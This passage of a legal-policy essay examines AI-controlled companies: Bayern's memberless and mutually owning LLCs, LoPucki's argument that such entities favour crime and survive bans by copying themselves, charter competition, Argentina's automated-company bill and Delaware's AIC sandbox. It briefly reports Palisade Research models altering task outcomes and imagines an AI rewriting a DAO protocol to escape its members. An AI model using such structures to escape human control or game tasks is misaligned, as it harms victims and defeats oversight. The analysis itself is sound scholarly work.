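This appears to satisfy even Delaware's rules, since Delaware requires only one member and its definition of "person" includes an LLC. American corporate law stops companies from voting shares held in a circle like this, but according to Bayern, LLC statutes usually contain no such rule. Scherer's argument from purpose is the only one of his objections that still applies to the pair. Scherer seems to have accepted that workarounds were possible. Bayern quotes a 2017 post in which Scherer saw nothing that would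 "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

Another version keeps human members but makes it nearly impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a nominal sum to join under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them promise in advance to vote no. Using four sympathetic people who agreed to act only unanimously would work almost as well.

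Human members create a risk of court-ordered dissolution that the paired companies avoid. Under the uniform act, any member can ask a court to dissolve the company when it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on business under its agreement, and the agreement cannot remove that right. A company with a thousand members therefore has a thousand potential petitioners. Most would probably lose, because an agreement that leaves every decision to an AI system is working as intended as long as the system keeps making decisions. In the paired arrangement, only the other company could petition. Delaware lets only a member or manager apply, and New York only a member, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 702*.

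Bayern uses these variants to argue that courts have no clear line to enforce, because a company whose thousand members can never agree is as free of human control as a company with no members. The argument is strong against a rule that only requires a company to have a member. It would be weaker against a rule that required a named human with the power to stop the system, because an agreement removing that power would break the rule.

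### Agents, filings and lawsuits

Delaware requires every LLC, including one run by an AI system, to keep a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. The company may be its own agent if it has a Delaware office that is open often enough for people to deliver papers there. If it uses an outside agent, it must give that agent the name of a natural person who can receive the agent's messages. If the agent files a resignation and the company does not appoint a replacement within 30 days, the state cancels the company's certificate of formation. Anyone suing the company then serves the papers on Delaware's Secretary of State.

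These rules again require human involvement, but they give the humans very little authority. The agent forwards papers and cannot veto a transaction, and an AI system with money could hire a commercial agent like any other client. Requiring an agent therefore makes the company easier to sue and shut down, but it doesn't make Bayern's structure unlawful.

The company would also have to respond when someone sued it, or lose by default. Bayern suggested that the founder could keep a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend claims. He also proposed that states could openly license such companies in return for an annual fee, a digital address for legal papers and a duty to pay court judgments. An LLC does not protect people from liability for their own negligence, so a founder who released a dangerous system could still have to pay for the harm it did.

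Officials may not notice who controls a company. Operating agreements are private, and a dishonest founder could list a member who does not exist. Bayern remarks in *Autonomous Organizations* that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording property deeds. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) regards this as a central danger, since states cannot forbid AI control of companies if they do not know who controls them.

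Some governments have since required companies to report the people who ultimately own or control them. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, counts the American and European reporting laws as a partial answer to LoPucki. The American law is now a poor answer for domestic companies, because the Treasury exempted them in March 2025. A foreign company that registers to do business in an American state may still have to report, so a foreign charter may attract more scrutiny on this point than an American one.

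### Who can take the controller to court

Other legal forms can separate a business from human owners. They differ mainly in who has the right to complain when whoever runs the business breaks its rules.

| Form | Who holds the assets | Who can enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | The company | Creditors and the state |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each company | Creditors and the state; each company against the other, in theory |
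| Purpose trust | The trustee | A named enforcer, or public officials if the purpose is charitable |
| Ownerless foundation | The foundation | Its board and, in many countries, a public supervisor or a court |
| Company with a nominee director | The company | The shareholders, and a liquidator if it fails |

A purpose trust holds property for an aim, such as keeping a particular AI system running, instead of for named people. English law traditionally refused to uphold most non-charitable purpose trusts because no beneficiary could ask a court to enforce them. Places that now allow them usually require an enforcer, whose job is to sue a trustee who departs from the purpose. A trust is not a legal person, so a trustee has to own the property, and an AI system cannot be a trustee. A company that the system runs might be able to act as trustee, but the enforcer could still sue the company.

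The foundation comes closer to what an ownerless AI business needs. It is a legal person with assets and a stated purpose but no shareholders, and people in continental Europe have long used it for charities and family wealth. It normally has a board, and Switzerland, for instance, puts most charitable foundations under a public supervisor. An AI system could make the decisions while the board approved them, but the arrangement could end if a board member stopped approving or a supervisor asked why the board never disagreed. Offshore centres have loosened some of these controls in their statutes on private foundations.

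A nominee director who approves whatever the AI system proposes still has legal duties to the company and can refuse to sign, but shareholders can replace a director who refuses. Appointing a nominee may be the only safe option for a corporation, since *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that American law requires corporate managers to be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. LoPucki argues more broadly that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries.

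An AI system would have the most freedom under the paired LLCs, because no insider has an independent reason to complain. For the same reason, they are the worst form for anyone who wants an AI-controlled entity to be accountable. A customer can sue for breach of contract, but nobody can sue on the grounds that the system has abandoned the founder's purpose for the company. A purpose trust with an active enforcer fills that gap but takes away some of the system's freedom.

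### Proposals and registrations

Bayern's idea reached a wider scientific readership in October 2023, when Daniel Gervais and John Nay published an essay in *Science* on what they called "interspecific law", a legal system with more than one species of participant. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary, *New analysis in Science explores artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, the framework for an LLC without members already exists. Gervais and Nay preferred putting AI agents inside legal entities to banning powerful AI, because an entity gives courts and regulators something to act against. LoPucki accepts the same legal premise but expects AI-controlled entities to do best in crime, where a business that nobody can imprison has an advantage. He also thinks competition between states for charters would defeat attempts to regulate these entities.

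Both positions assume that the memberless company works. Under the statutes above, that is plausible under the uniform act and doubtful in New York and Delaware. Public attempts to put AI into a legal entity have been more cautious than the theory. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO, or hold its own membership interest in one. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body governed partly or wholly by code on a blockchain. The clinic's work was legal research, and its plan is more open to legal challenge than Bayern's because it would make the AI system itself a member, and company statutes generally reserve membership for persons.

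The best-known case involving real money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey put on social media in 2024. It promoted a cryptocurrency, and the tokens that people sent to its digital wallet came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper. Ayrey announced plans for a non-profit to look after the chatbot and its assets until the law allowed the chatbot to own itself. The non-profit would own the assets and the people running it would be responsible for them, so the chatbot would gain no economic rights.

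Brensing, an independent researcher, has announced a pilot that would use limited companies in the European Union. AI systems would run operating companies with narrow purposes, and a human-controlled holding company would own those companies and bear ultimate liability. In May 2026 he described the pilot as "under development", a stage short of registration. The pilot would test whether European registries and banks accept a company that AI runs day to day, but the holding company could still shut the AI system down.

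## Why a government would offer charters to AI-controlled companies

A government that charters companies is selling legal status. It collects a fee for each registration and usually another every year, and local lawyers and agents earn money from the paperwork. If the companies trade abroad, most of the people they cheat or injure live abroad too. A host state could therefore profit from chartering AI-controlled companies even if they did more harm than good overall. Its yearly payoff is roughly

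*payoff* = *fN* + *L* − *sD* − *pC*.

Here *f* is the annual fee, *N* is the number of companies and *L* is what they spend locally. *D* is the harm they do worldwide, and *s* is the share of it that falls on the host's residents. The chance that foreign governments or banks punish the host in a given year is *p*, and *C* is what that would cost the host.

The numbers below are invented. In each case, the host registers 10,000 companies and charges each $1,000 a year, and the companies together cause $100 million of harm.

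| $ million a year (invented) | Small island | Large economy | Island with a big finance industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Local spending | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to residents | −0.1 (0.1% of the total) | −25 (25%) | −0.1 (0.1%) |
| Expected penalties | −5 (10% chance of 50) | −1 (1% chance of 100) | −30 (10% chance of 300) |
| Payoff | 9.9 | −11 | −15.1 |

The small island gains $9.9 million, or $165 for each resident if 60,000 people live there, while foreigners bear $99.9 million of harm. The large economy loses because a quarter of the victims are its own people. The other island collects the same fees and has equally few victims among its residents, but foreign governments could damage its finance industry. These sums exclude customers' gains from the companies' services, so they describe only the host's incentive.

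### Why small states undercut large ones

Economists worked out the effect of a country's size by studying tax competition. In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) modelled two neighbouring countries that compete for the same tax base. Shoppers can cross the border to pay the lower tax, but the trip costs more for those who live farther away.

Suppose the large country has 1,000 shoppers and the small one 100, and each shopper buys one item. Crossing from the large country costs each shopper between nothing and $10, with the costs spread evenly over that range. If each government sets the tax that raises the most money given the other's choice, the large country charges $7 per item and the small one $4. At those rates 300 people cross the border. The small country collects $1,600, mostly from foreigners, and the large one collects $4,900. The small country sets the lower rate because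 it has few shoppers of its own, so it loses little revenue by taxing them less.

Kanbur and Keen also found that the two countries would disagree about a remedy. If both had to charge $5, nobody would cross and the small country's revenue would fall to $500. A minimum tax of $5 would work better for both. The large country would then raise its own rate to $7.50, 250 people would still cross, and revenue would rise to $1,750 in the small country and $5,625 in the large one.

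The undercutting result applies easily to charters, since a small state has few companies of its own and nearly all its customers would be foreign. The minimum-tax result applies less well. A higher minimum tax brings the small state money, but a rule that every AI-run company must have a human director brings it nothing unless the director is a local resident who charges for the service.

Joel Slemrod and John Wilson described tax havens in 2009 as "parasitic". In their model, havens use real resources to help foreign firms hide income, and other countries use real resources to try to stop them. Those other countries would be better off if some or all of the havens disappeared. Offshore work draws people and money away from ordinary production, which matters little on an island that produces little else, so small countries are the ones that choose to become havens.

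The evidence supports the argument about size. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, recorded when 48 havens passed their offshore laws. He measured demand for a country's offshore services by how heavily other countries taxed, giving more weight to large and nearby ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand raised the probability that a very small country became a haven by 97 per cent. The effect was weaker for larger countries and disappeared for those above the smallest quarter.

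Countries that became havens ended up with about 40 per cent more output per person than comparable countries that did not. The Cayman Islands, which charge $500 to register a trust and $500 a year after that, got a third of their tax revenue from offshore business in 2020.

The word "parasitic" needs some qualification, because Laffitte found no significant effect of havens on other countries' total tax revenue or output. Those countries made up the lost revenue by taxing labour more heavily relative to capital, so the cost fell on workers.

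If bans on AI ownership had the same effect as high taxes did, each new ban in a large economy would make it more attractive for a small one to host AI-controlled companies. The American laws passed so far create little demand for such hosts, because they do not restrict companies run by AI. But a host could respond quickly if demand appeared. Laffitte reports that some havens copied one another's statutes, as several Pacific islands did in the 1980s, and that havens facing new competitors tended to adopt their neighbours' laws. Later hosts could likewise copy the first workable statute for ownerless AI companies.

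### Why hosts tend to be well governed

Governments that sell legal status for tax purposes tend to be better run than those that don't. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compared about 200 countries and territories using an index of political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption and similar qualities. Havens averaged 0.73 on this index and other places −0.13. After allowing for income, location and other differences, moving from Brazil's standard of government to Portugal's raised the likelihood of being a haven from 26 to 61 per cent for a typical country with fewer than a million people.

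A low tax rate may be worth little to investors if the next government could raise it or seize their investment. American firms' investment responded much more strongly to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. A badly governed country that cut its taxes would therefore give up revenue and attract few investors.

It is less certain that good government came first, because many havens had been operating for decades by 2004, the year of the main data, and offshore money may have paid for some of their good government. Dharmapala (2023), in *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*, notes that a measure of bureaucratic efficiency from the early 1980s also predicts which countries are havens. This gives some support to the view that good government came first, but the measure covers only a few havens, some of which were already well established by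 then.

An ownerless AI company would have an unusually strong need for a stable host, because if a government struck it off the register, no shareholder could claim the assets and start again elsewhere. The company would want courts that confirm its legal existence, officials who answer letters from foreign banks, and a legislature unlikely to change the law after bad publicity. Dharmapala suggests that small places can promise low taxes more credibly than large ones because they have little political demand for high corporate taxes. Their promises to leave company law alone may similarly be more credible if few residents care how foreign-owned or ownerless companies are run.

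A fraudster who needs a shell company for six weeks only needs a certificate that looks valid, and hardly cares whether the host will honour it in ten years. Liberia, one of the few poorly governed havens, has long sold ship registrations on a large scale. Dharmapala and Hines's finding is therefore a much better guide to where lasting AI businesses would register than to where disposable ones would.

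Dharmapala adds that some places become tax havens by accident. A small territory may have no corporate tax because an income tax is too expensive to administer, and multinational companies can then shift profits there. Company law could also create havens by accident. If Bayern is right about companies without members, a state may already be hosting AI-controlled companies without having decided to.

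### Delaware and the race between states

Delaware has made more of the charter business than any other American state. The Delaware Department of State's *Corporate Franchise* (2026) counts 2,287,728 registered entities at the end of 2025, more than two for every resident, and 334,461 of them were new that year. Its main source of charter revenue is the franchise tax, which corporations pay for being registered there and which does not depend on their profits. The figures for the year to June 2026 come from the Delaware Department of Finance's *Monthly Financial Report* (2026):

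| Source | $ million |
|---|---|
| Corporate franchise tax | 1,329.4 |
| Annual tax on LLCs and limited partnerships | 557.1 |
| Business entity fees | 186.1 |
| Total | 2,072.7 |

After refunds of franchise tax, that is about 29 per cent of the state's net general revenue. *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) puts the share higher, at more than a third of the operating budget. Higher estimates like this probably result from counting unclaimed property, much of which goes to Delaware because the companies holding it are registered there.

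William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that the fees states earn from registering companies had corrupted corporate law. Managers usually choose where a company registers, so a state that wants fees will write rules that managers like, at the shareholders' expense. Other states must then follow or lose business. Cary called this a race to the bottom and wanted federal minimum standards.

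Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that shareholders would notice if a state's law let managers take a company's money for themselves. Investors would pay less for the company's shares, raising capital would become harder, and a rival might buy the company cheaply and dismiss the managers. States would therefore do better by offering laws that made companies more valuable. Roberta Romano developed this view in 1993, calling the competition the "genius of American corporate law". She thought that fees made small states attentive to investors. A national government, for which such fees are a negligible share of revenue, would have much less reason to respond to investors' concerns.

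Recent departures from Delaware fit both Winter's account and Cary's. *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Dell's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to move its registration to Texas. Winter's supporters can cite the investors' approval, but Cary's can reply that managers normally propose such moves and that Dell's founder holds a large share of the votes.

Winter's argument depends on somebody with money at stake who can leave or demand a lower price. An ownerless AI company has no shareholders to apply that pressure, though lenders and suppliers would apply some of it, since they could charge more or refuse to deal with a company whose charter made debts hard to collect. A pedestrian hit by the company's delivery robot never agreed to deal with it and cannot demand better terms. Winter's optimistic view therefore applies to those who choose to do business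 with AI-controlled companies, while Cary's worry about badly designed law applies to everyone else.

### LoPucki's case that competition defeats control

LoPucki thinks that both sides of this debate have looked too narrowly at managers and shareholders. Company law also determines who may control a company and what the police can find out about it. If companies can choose their regulator and would prefer none, he argues, the race ends in no meaningful regulation. His argument about AI runs as follows:

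1. An AI system can lawfully control most kinds of company.
2. A company gives the system an identity with which it can open accounts, rent property and sue.
3. Some people will launch such companies, whether for profit, ideology, terrorism, curiosity or to avoid liability.
4. A company with no human in charge has its greatest advantage in crime.
5. Governments do not know who controls the companies they charter.
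6. A company can move to another state's law without moving its operations.
7. Governments that want fees will not tighten their rules, because customers would leave.

LoPucki tested whether a corporation needs human directors by registering one without a board. Delaware law requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate of his BA 230 Corporation states that it has no board and that an LLC manages it instead, and Delaware accepted the filing. This is evidence against the common view that corporations must have human managers, although a judge could still disagree with the registry.

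LoPucki bases his claim about crime on a comparison with human criminals. An AI-controlled company has nobody to imprison, and it feels no pity, though somebody could design it to act as though it did. It can also copy itself. He imagines ten places that are each 90 per cent likely to ban such companies, and remarks that a company with a copy in each would expect to survive in one. One is the average number of surviving copies, but the chance that at least one survives would be about 65 per cent if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if governments tended to follow each other.

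A company is useful to a criminal AI system mainly after the crime. A program can extort cryptocurrency without any legal status, but it cannot easily spend the money on a warehouse or a lawsuit. It could pose as a human, but somebody might discover that the person does not exist. A registered company is real, and other businesses are used to dealing with different employees over time.

Bayern has argued that an AI system with one willing human partner can already do almost everything an AI-controlled company could. LoPucki answers that the partner might refuse to go along with a murder and can go to prison for taking part. In his later essay, Bayern acknowledges the "honest horror" that his idea provoked but leaves weighing its risks and benefits for another time.

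LoPucki is right that the threat of prison would not deter an AI system, but he gives less weight to other ways of stopping it. A court can halt a company's business by freezing its bank account, even if nothing inside the company fears the loss. The bankers, landlords and server operators it depends on can also go to prison for helping it. His argument is most convincing for crimes that need few such helpers. An advantage in crime also doesn't mean that most AI-controlled companies would be criminal, since an honest translation business saves on salaries too.

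Ownership disclosure is the best test of LoPucki's claim that competition blocks reform. By 2018 the United States and 36 other members of an international anti-money-laundering body had agreed that governments should be able to find out who controls a company. A disclosure bill had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki gave it little chance, but Congress passed a disclosure law in January 2021. Four years later the Treasury exempted domestic companies, which left the American market for anonymous companies much as he had described it. This suggests that reform is possible but hard to sustain, which is weaker than his claim that regulating AI control is "virtually impossible".

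He concludes that governments must stop competing to sell charters, but he thinks they are unlikely to stop. His conclusion follows only if these governments will accept any customer who pays.

### Why a host might turn the business away

Even tax havens are less common than one would expect from the fees they can earn. In the data Dharmapala reviews, 44 of 75 small countries and territories are not havens. Some could not make a credible offer, and others may have decided that becoming a haven wasn't worth the trouble.

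Delaware has a strong reason to be careful about its reputation. Legislators raised the annual LLC rate from $300 to $400 in May 2026, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a local policy group. At that rate, 10,000 AI-controlled LLCs would bring in $4 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the state's revenue. If a scandal drove away one per cent of Delaware's existing charter business, the state would lose about $20 million. However, the Delaware Department of Finance (2026) forecast in June that franchise tax revenue would stay at $1,344 million in both 2027 and 2028, so a new line of business may look more attractive than it did when that revenue was growing.

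Banks pose a greater risk to a small island. Its own banks usually need accounts at larger foreign banks to send and receive dollars, and the foreign banks earn little from these accounts. In 2015 and 2016, foreign banks cut off or restricted most of Belize's banks, citing the cost of guarding against money laundering. If a foreign bank thought a host's register was full of companies with no identifiable human behind them, it could drop every bank on the island, including those with no AI-controlled customers. No host has yet registered enough of these companies to show whether banks would react this way.

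The threat deters established financial centres most, as the last column of the invented figures shows. An island with a large fund industry would risk $300 million to earn $15 million. A newcomer without such an industry has less to lose, but lacks the courts, lawyers and record of stability that would attract a long-lived company. The places best able to offer a dependable charter therefore often have the most reason to refuse one, or to require a human director and proof of who stands behind the company. Blacklists like those governments have used against tax havens would strengthen this effect.

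A host may also attract too few customers. In the invented small-island example, each company brings residents $1,500 in fees and local spending and causes them $10 in harm. If the expected penalties stay at $5 million, the island needs about 3,400 companies to break even. The known attempts to put AI into a company so far are a handful of pilots and plans, and a business that only needs someone to sign documents can hire a nominee director at home. A host that did succeed would soon face imitators, who could copy its statute for little more than legal fees.

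These calculations treat fees as the main benefit, which suits an island better than a country of tens of millions. A larger host would need much more local spending, for example from AI developers opening offices or building data centres there. Even Delaware's leaders asked the University of Delaware to study how the charter trade affects jobs and economic activity, according to Bouthier. A company that exists only as an entry in a register employs almost nobody, so a large country that hoped for an industry would have to attract the people who build AI systems as well as the companies those systems run.

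## Argentina's bill and Delaware's proposed test scheme

Two governments have published terms for companies that AI would run day to day. Argentina's bill requires these companies to have several humans, although President Milei promised companies that would need none. Delaware proposes a temporary trial in which every company would have an owner who must keep it funded.

### Milei's offer

The Argentine government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, to replace a company law dating from 1972. Within a week, Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* and pledged to keep AI "unregulated", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). He also promised a low corporate tax rate and a new legal category, the "non-human corporation". The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes him as saying of this category, "Human shareholders may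 participate, but are not required." Compact's *The Meaning of Milei’s AI Gamble* reports that he compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company and wanted Buenos Aires to become the Amsterdam of AI.

His legal example was *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so the ruling left the DAO's members without the limited liability that shareholders have. That gives human investors in a DAO a reason to want a charter, but it is barely relevant to companies with no humans in them.

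Milei also wrote that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports. These are the people who ultimately own or control a company, including through any intermediate entities. An ownerless company would have nobody to disclose, so this requirement is hard to reconcile with the promise that human shareholders are optional.

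### What "automated" means in the draft

The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is dated May 28, the day before the bill went to Congress. It has no single category matching Milei's description. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who designed the bill, told senators it would introduce automated companies and DAOs, which he treated as separate, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*.

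Article 14 covers automated companies, which do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees or other human resources for ordinary operations. Any type of company in the draft can be automated. The founder of an irrigation business in Mendoza, for example, could register an ordinary simplified company, declare in its articles that AI agents run the pumps and the billing, and add "Automatizada" to its name. The company would be liable with its own assets for any damage the agents caused.

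The irrigation company would still need an owner. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a business from which they expect to benefit, and article 10 requires the founding document to identify them. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be the member, but another company can. Article 24 lets one single-member company own another, which may be what Milei meant when he called human shareholders optional. It does not settle whether two such companies could own each other, as in Bayern's paired LLCs. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) overstates the plan in its summary, which says that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders.

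Article 14 does not exempt automated companies from the rules on directors, so the rules for the chosen type of company presumably still apply. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does. The irrigation company's director could therefore let the AI agents make every decision but would still be answerable for those decisions.

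Articles 20 and 21 of the draft also forbid anyone to pose as a member on another's behalf, and make those who do so liable without limit if the company cannot pay. The rule would clearly cover someone who held shares for a hidden investor, but it might not cover someone who held them while an AI system made the decisions, because that shareholder would not be concealing another person.

### The people a DAO would need

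Articles 258 to 265 create a new type of company, the DAO, which can make decisions and distribute profits according to a protocol, meaning a set of technical and governance rules. The definition does not mention AI, and it excludes companies that use blockchain only to keep records.

| Role in the DAO | What the person does | What the person may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Signs the founding document and registers the DAO | Set-up obligations, until registration |
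| Legal representative, who must be human | Signs wherever an act needs a human | Harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the articles or instructions |
| Member | Holds a share, usually as a digital token | Normally only the promised contribution |
| Compliance officer | Deals with the anti-money-laundering authority, where the DAO must register with it | The same as any other representative |

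Under article 262, the promoter has unlimited liability, but only for obligations from setting up and registering the DAO. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. If registration happened in March, a customer who lost money in April would have no claim against the promoter under this article. The Next Web nonetheless writes that the bill "still needs a human on the hook for its debts", and critics it cites treat the promoter's unlimited liability as a continuing safeguard, though perhaps a thin one.

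The human representative is a weaker safeguard than a human administrator would be. An administrator decides what a company does, while a representative binds it in dealings with others. Article 260 requires only a representative, and article 258 lets the protocol make the decisions. A representative who follows the protocol's instructions is also fairly safe from liability, since disobeying those instructions is one of the grounds for liability.

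The identification rules would be more of an obstacle to an ownerless business. The protocol must ensure that only people or companies with verified identities can acquire shares, and it must link every share to its holder at all times. A DAO that fails to do this can lose its registration. If someone removes these checks from the protocol, the DAO dissolves automatically once the change is registered. An AI system that tried to free itself from the DAO's members by rewriting the code would therefore dissolve the company it controlled, provided that someone registered the change. Officials could find these rules hard to enforce, because they would need a court order to inspect any part of the protocol that is a trade secret.

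### Harari's reply and Milei's answer

Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times*. As Trowers & Hamlins summarise his argument, a human chief executive fears both the company's bankruptcy and prison, whereas an AI system could fear only the bankruptcy. He pointed to experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek that were likely to lose competitive tasks changed the outcome in ways their designers had not anticipated. An AI system running a company might likewise try to get round a country's laws.

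Harari also used Milei's historical comparison against him. In 1619 the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta, built Batavia in its place, and went on to rule the region from there as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because humans owned and ran the Dutch company and the risk of punishment did not restrain them. It gives states more reason to worry about very powerful companies than about companies without people.

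*Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that Milei responded on June 8. He argued that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, since officials would have a named entity to deal with instead of software operating out of sight. The category would make such businesses easier to identify. Anyone dealing with the irrigation company could see the word "Automatizada" and look up its registered address for free. But the public file would contain no accounts, so they could not tell whether the company had enough money to pay a claim.

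Suleyman agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The bill gives AI agents no legal standing, since the company holds all the rights, so his objection applies more to Milei's description of the bill than to its provisions.

The disagreement over deterrence is harder to settle, because it depends on how much control the directors and representatives have in practice. If they understand the AI system and can stop it, the threat of prosecuting them still deters the company. If they sign whatever the system produces, Harari's criticism applies even though humans fill all the required positions.

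### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee began its hearings on June 24. Sturzenegger told senators that a country that wants to lead must bring new technologies into its law, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. He saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the company registry in Buenos Aires, added that the bill did not change the existing rules on civil and criminal liability. But those rules can still leave a gap if criminal law assumes that a person made a decision and no person did.

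The bill then stalled until Milei's party revived it on August 11, according to Ybarra (2026) in *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*. At that day's hearing, Ricardo Nissen, who had run the same registry under the previous government, said the bill would turn companies into a trap that made the rich richer. La Prensa's *Mirada enfrentadas en el debate por las “Sociedades Automatizadas” y las DAO* (2026) reports that he clashed with Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate. While in office, Nissen had resisted the simplified companies allowed by an earlier law because he saw them as tools for money laundering and tax evasion.

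Much of the opposition had little to do with AI. At the next hearing, officials from La Pampa and La Rioja provinces complained that the bill intruded on provincial powers, and one professor criticised it for imposing no environmental or human-rights duties on large companies. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) also records support from two company-law specialists, who praised the bill's flexibility and its methods for resolving shareholder disputes. Because the bill replaces the whole of company law, its provision for automated companies could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as senators' desire for faster paperwork or a dispute over provincial registers.

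The government conceded the central point in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports Bullrich's announcement that automated companies would need a responsible person. Bullrich spoke of flesh-and-blood people being responsible, and the newspaper concludes that the change rules out a company with no human participation. But the report also describes the responsible person as "human or legal", and says that the board would need at least one company capable of controlling the automated systems. If a company can fill the role, an AI system might run that company too. The amendment would prevent this only if it required a human at some point in the chain of responsibility.

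A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, is clearer. It would also recognise automated companies with limited liability, but each would need a human living in Argentina who is responsible for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would lapse for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the directors and any members who had tolerated it would owe those debts personally.

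The SIMOSO bill would require companies above a certain size or level of risk to insure against damage by their systems. All automated companies would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important decisions. If they also chose to register their critical algorithms, the law would presume that the responsible human had taken proper care. If a DAO operated anonymously, those who controlled the protocol in practice or profited from it would have unlimited liability.

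Pessarini (2026) reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* that Congress was still discussing the government's bill in committee on September 27. She traces the idea to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, and quotes the campaigner Oscar Soria, who called legal personality for autonomous AI irresponsible and dangerous. The bill's status as of December 2026 is unclear. The draft would take effect 180 days after publication, so even if Congress had passed it on September 28, nobody could register an automated company under it before late March 2027.

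### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed the state's plan with John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai and co-wrote the *Science* essay on "interspecific law". *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an AI agent manages daily affairs. AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials let selected businesses operate under special rules.

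Suppose a software firm wants an AI agent to run a travel agency. The firm would apply to a committee that would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice, the head of its AI Commission, and some outside lawyers and technologists. If the committee approved, the travel agency could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name, all at the AI agent's direction. The software firm would be the travel agency's sole member and would have to keep it adequately capitalised.

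The agency would have to log its activities and tell customers that it was an authorised test entity not endorsed by the state, when the test would end, and how to complain. It could not go into banking. Officials could suspend it, withdraw its authorisation, or ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The scheme would end after 30 months, and the state legislature would decide what should follow.

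The software firm would not owe the agency's debts unless it had failed to capitalise the agency or had used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. Consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full.

An AIC would give an AI agent less independence than the memberless LLC that Bayern describes, because an AIC always has an owner. Its legal position would be more certain, however, because the law would explicitly allow an AI agent to manage it. A judge could still reject LoPucki's corporation without a board, even though Delaware accepted it. In return for this certainty, the AIC's owner would accept a capital requirement, a log and official supervision, none of which an ordinary LLC involves.

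Two features of the plan deserve more scrutiny. First, Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to take part, so an AI firm would help design the rules for AI firms. Second, appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the Delaware Supreme Court, so the Chief Justice could be asked to rule on dissolving a company that he or she had helped to admit.

It is also unclear whether a bill has followed. In November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre still wrote of Delaware's interest in such a company. The state's legislature normally sits from January to the end of June, so a bill drafted after the July announcement would ordinarily wait until January 2027.

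### Would the business otherwise go abroad?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies is unlikely to work, and that without an accountable home in the United States, the activity "will migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure". Milei's argument is more about concealment than about businesses moving abroad, since he hopes they will move to Argentina.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no examples of businesses that have left, and an AIC may not keep the ones most likely to go. The software firm with the travel agency could already use an ordinary LLC and name an employee as manager, so it had little reason to leave. A founder who wanted a company with no owner could not have one under the Delaware scheme, and a fraudster would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

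The argument is more convincing for an honest business whose insurers or suppliers refuse to deal with an AI manager until a statute confirms the manager's powers. If another country passed such a statute first, that business might well register there. Delaware, which relies heavily on charter fees, would then lose a customer it could have supervised.

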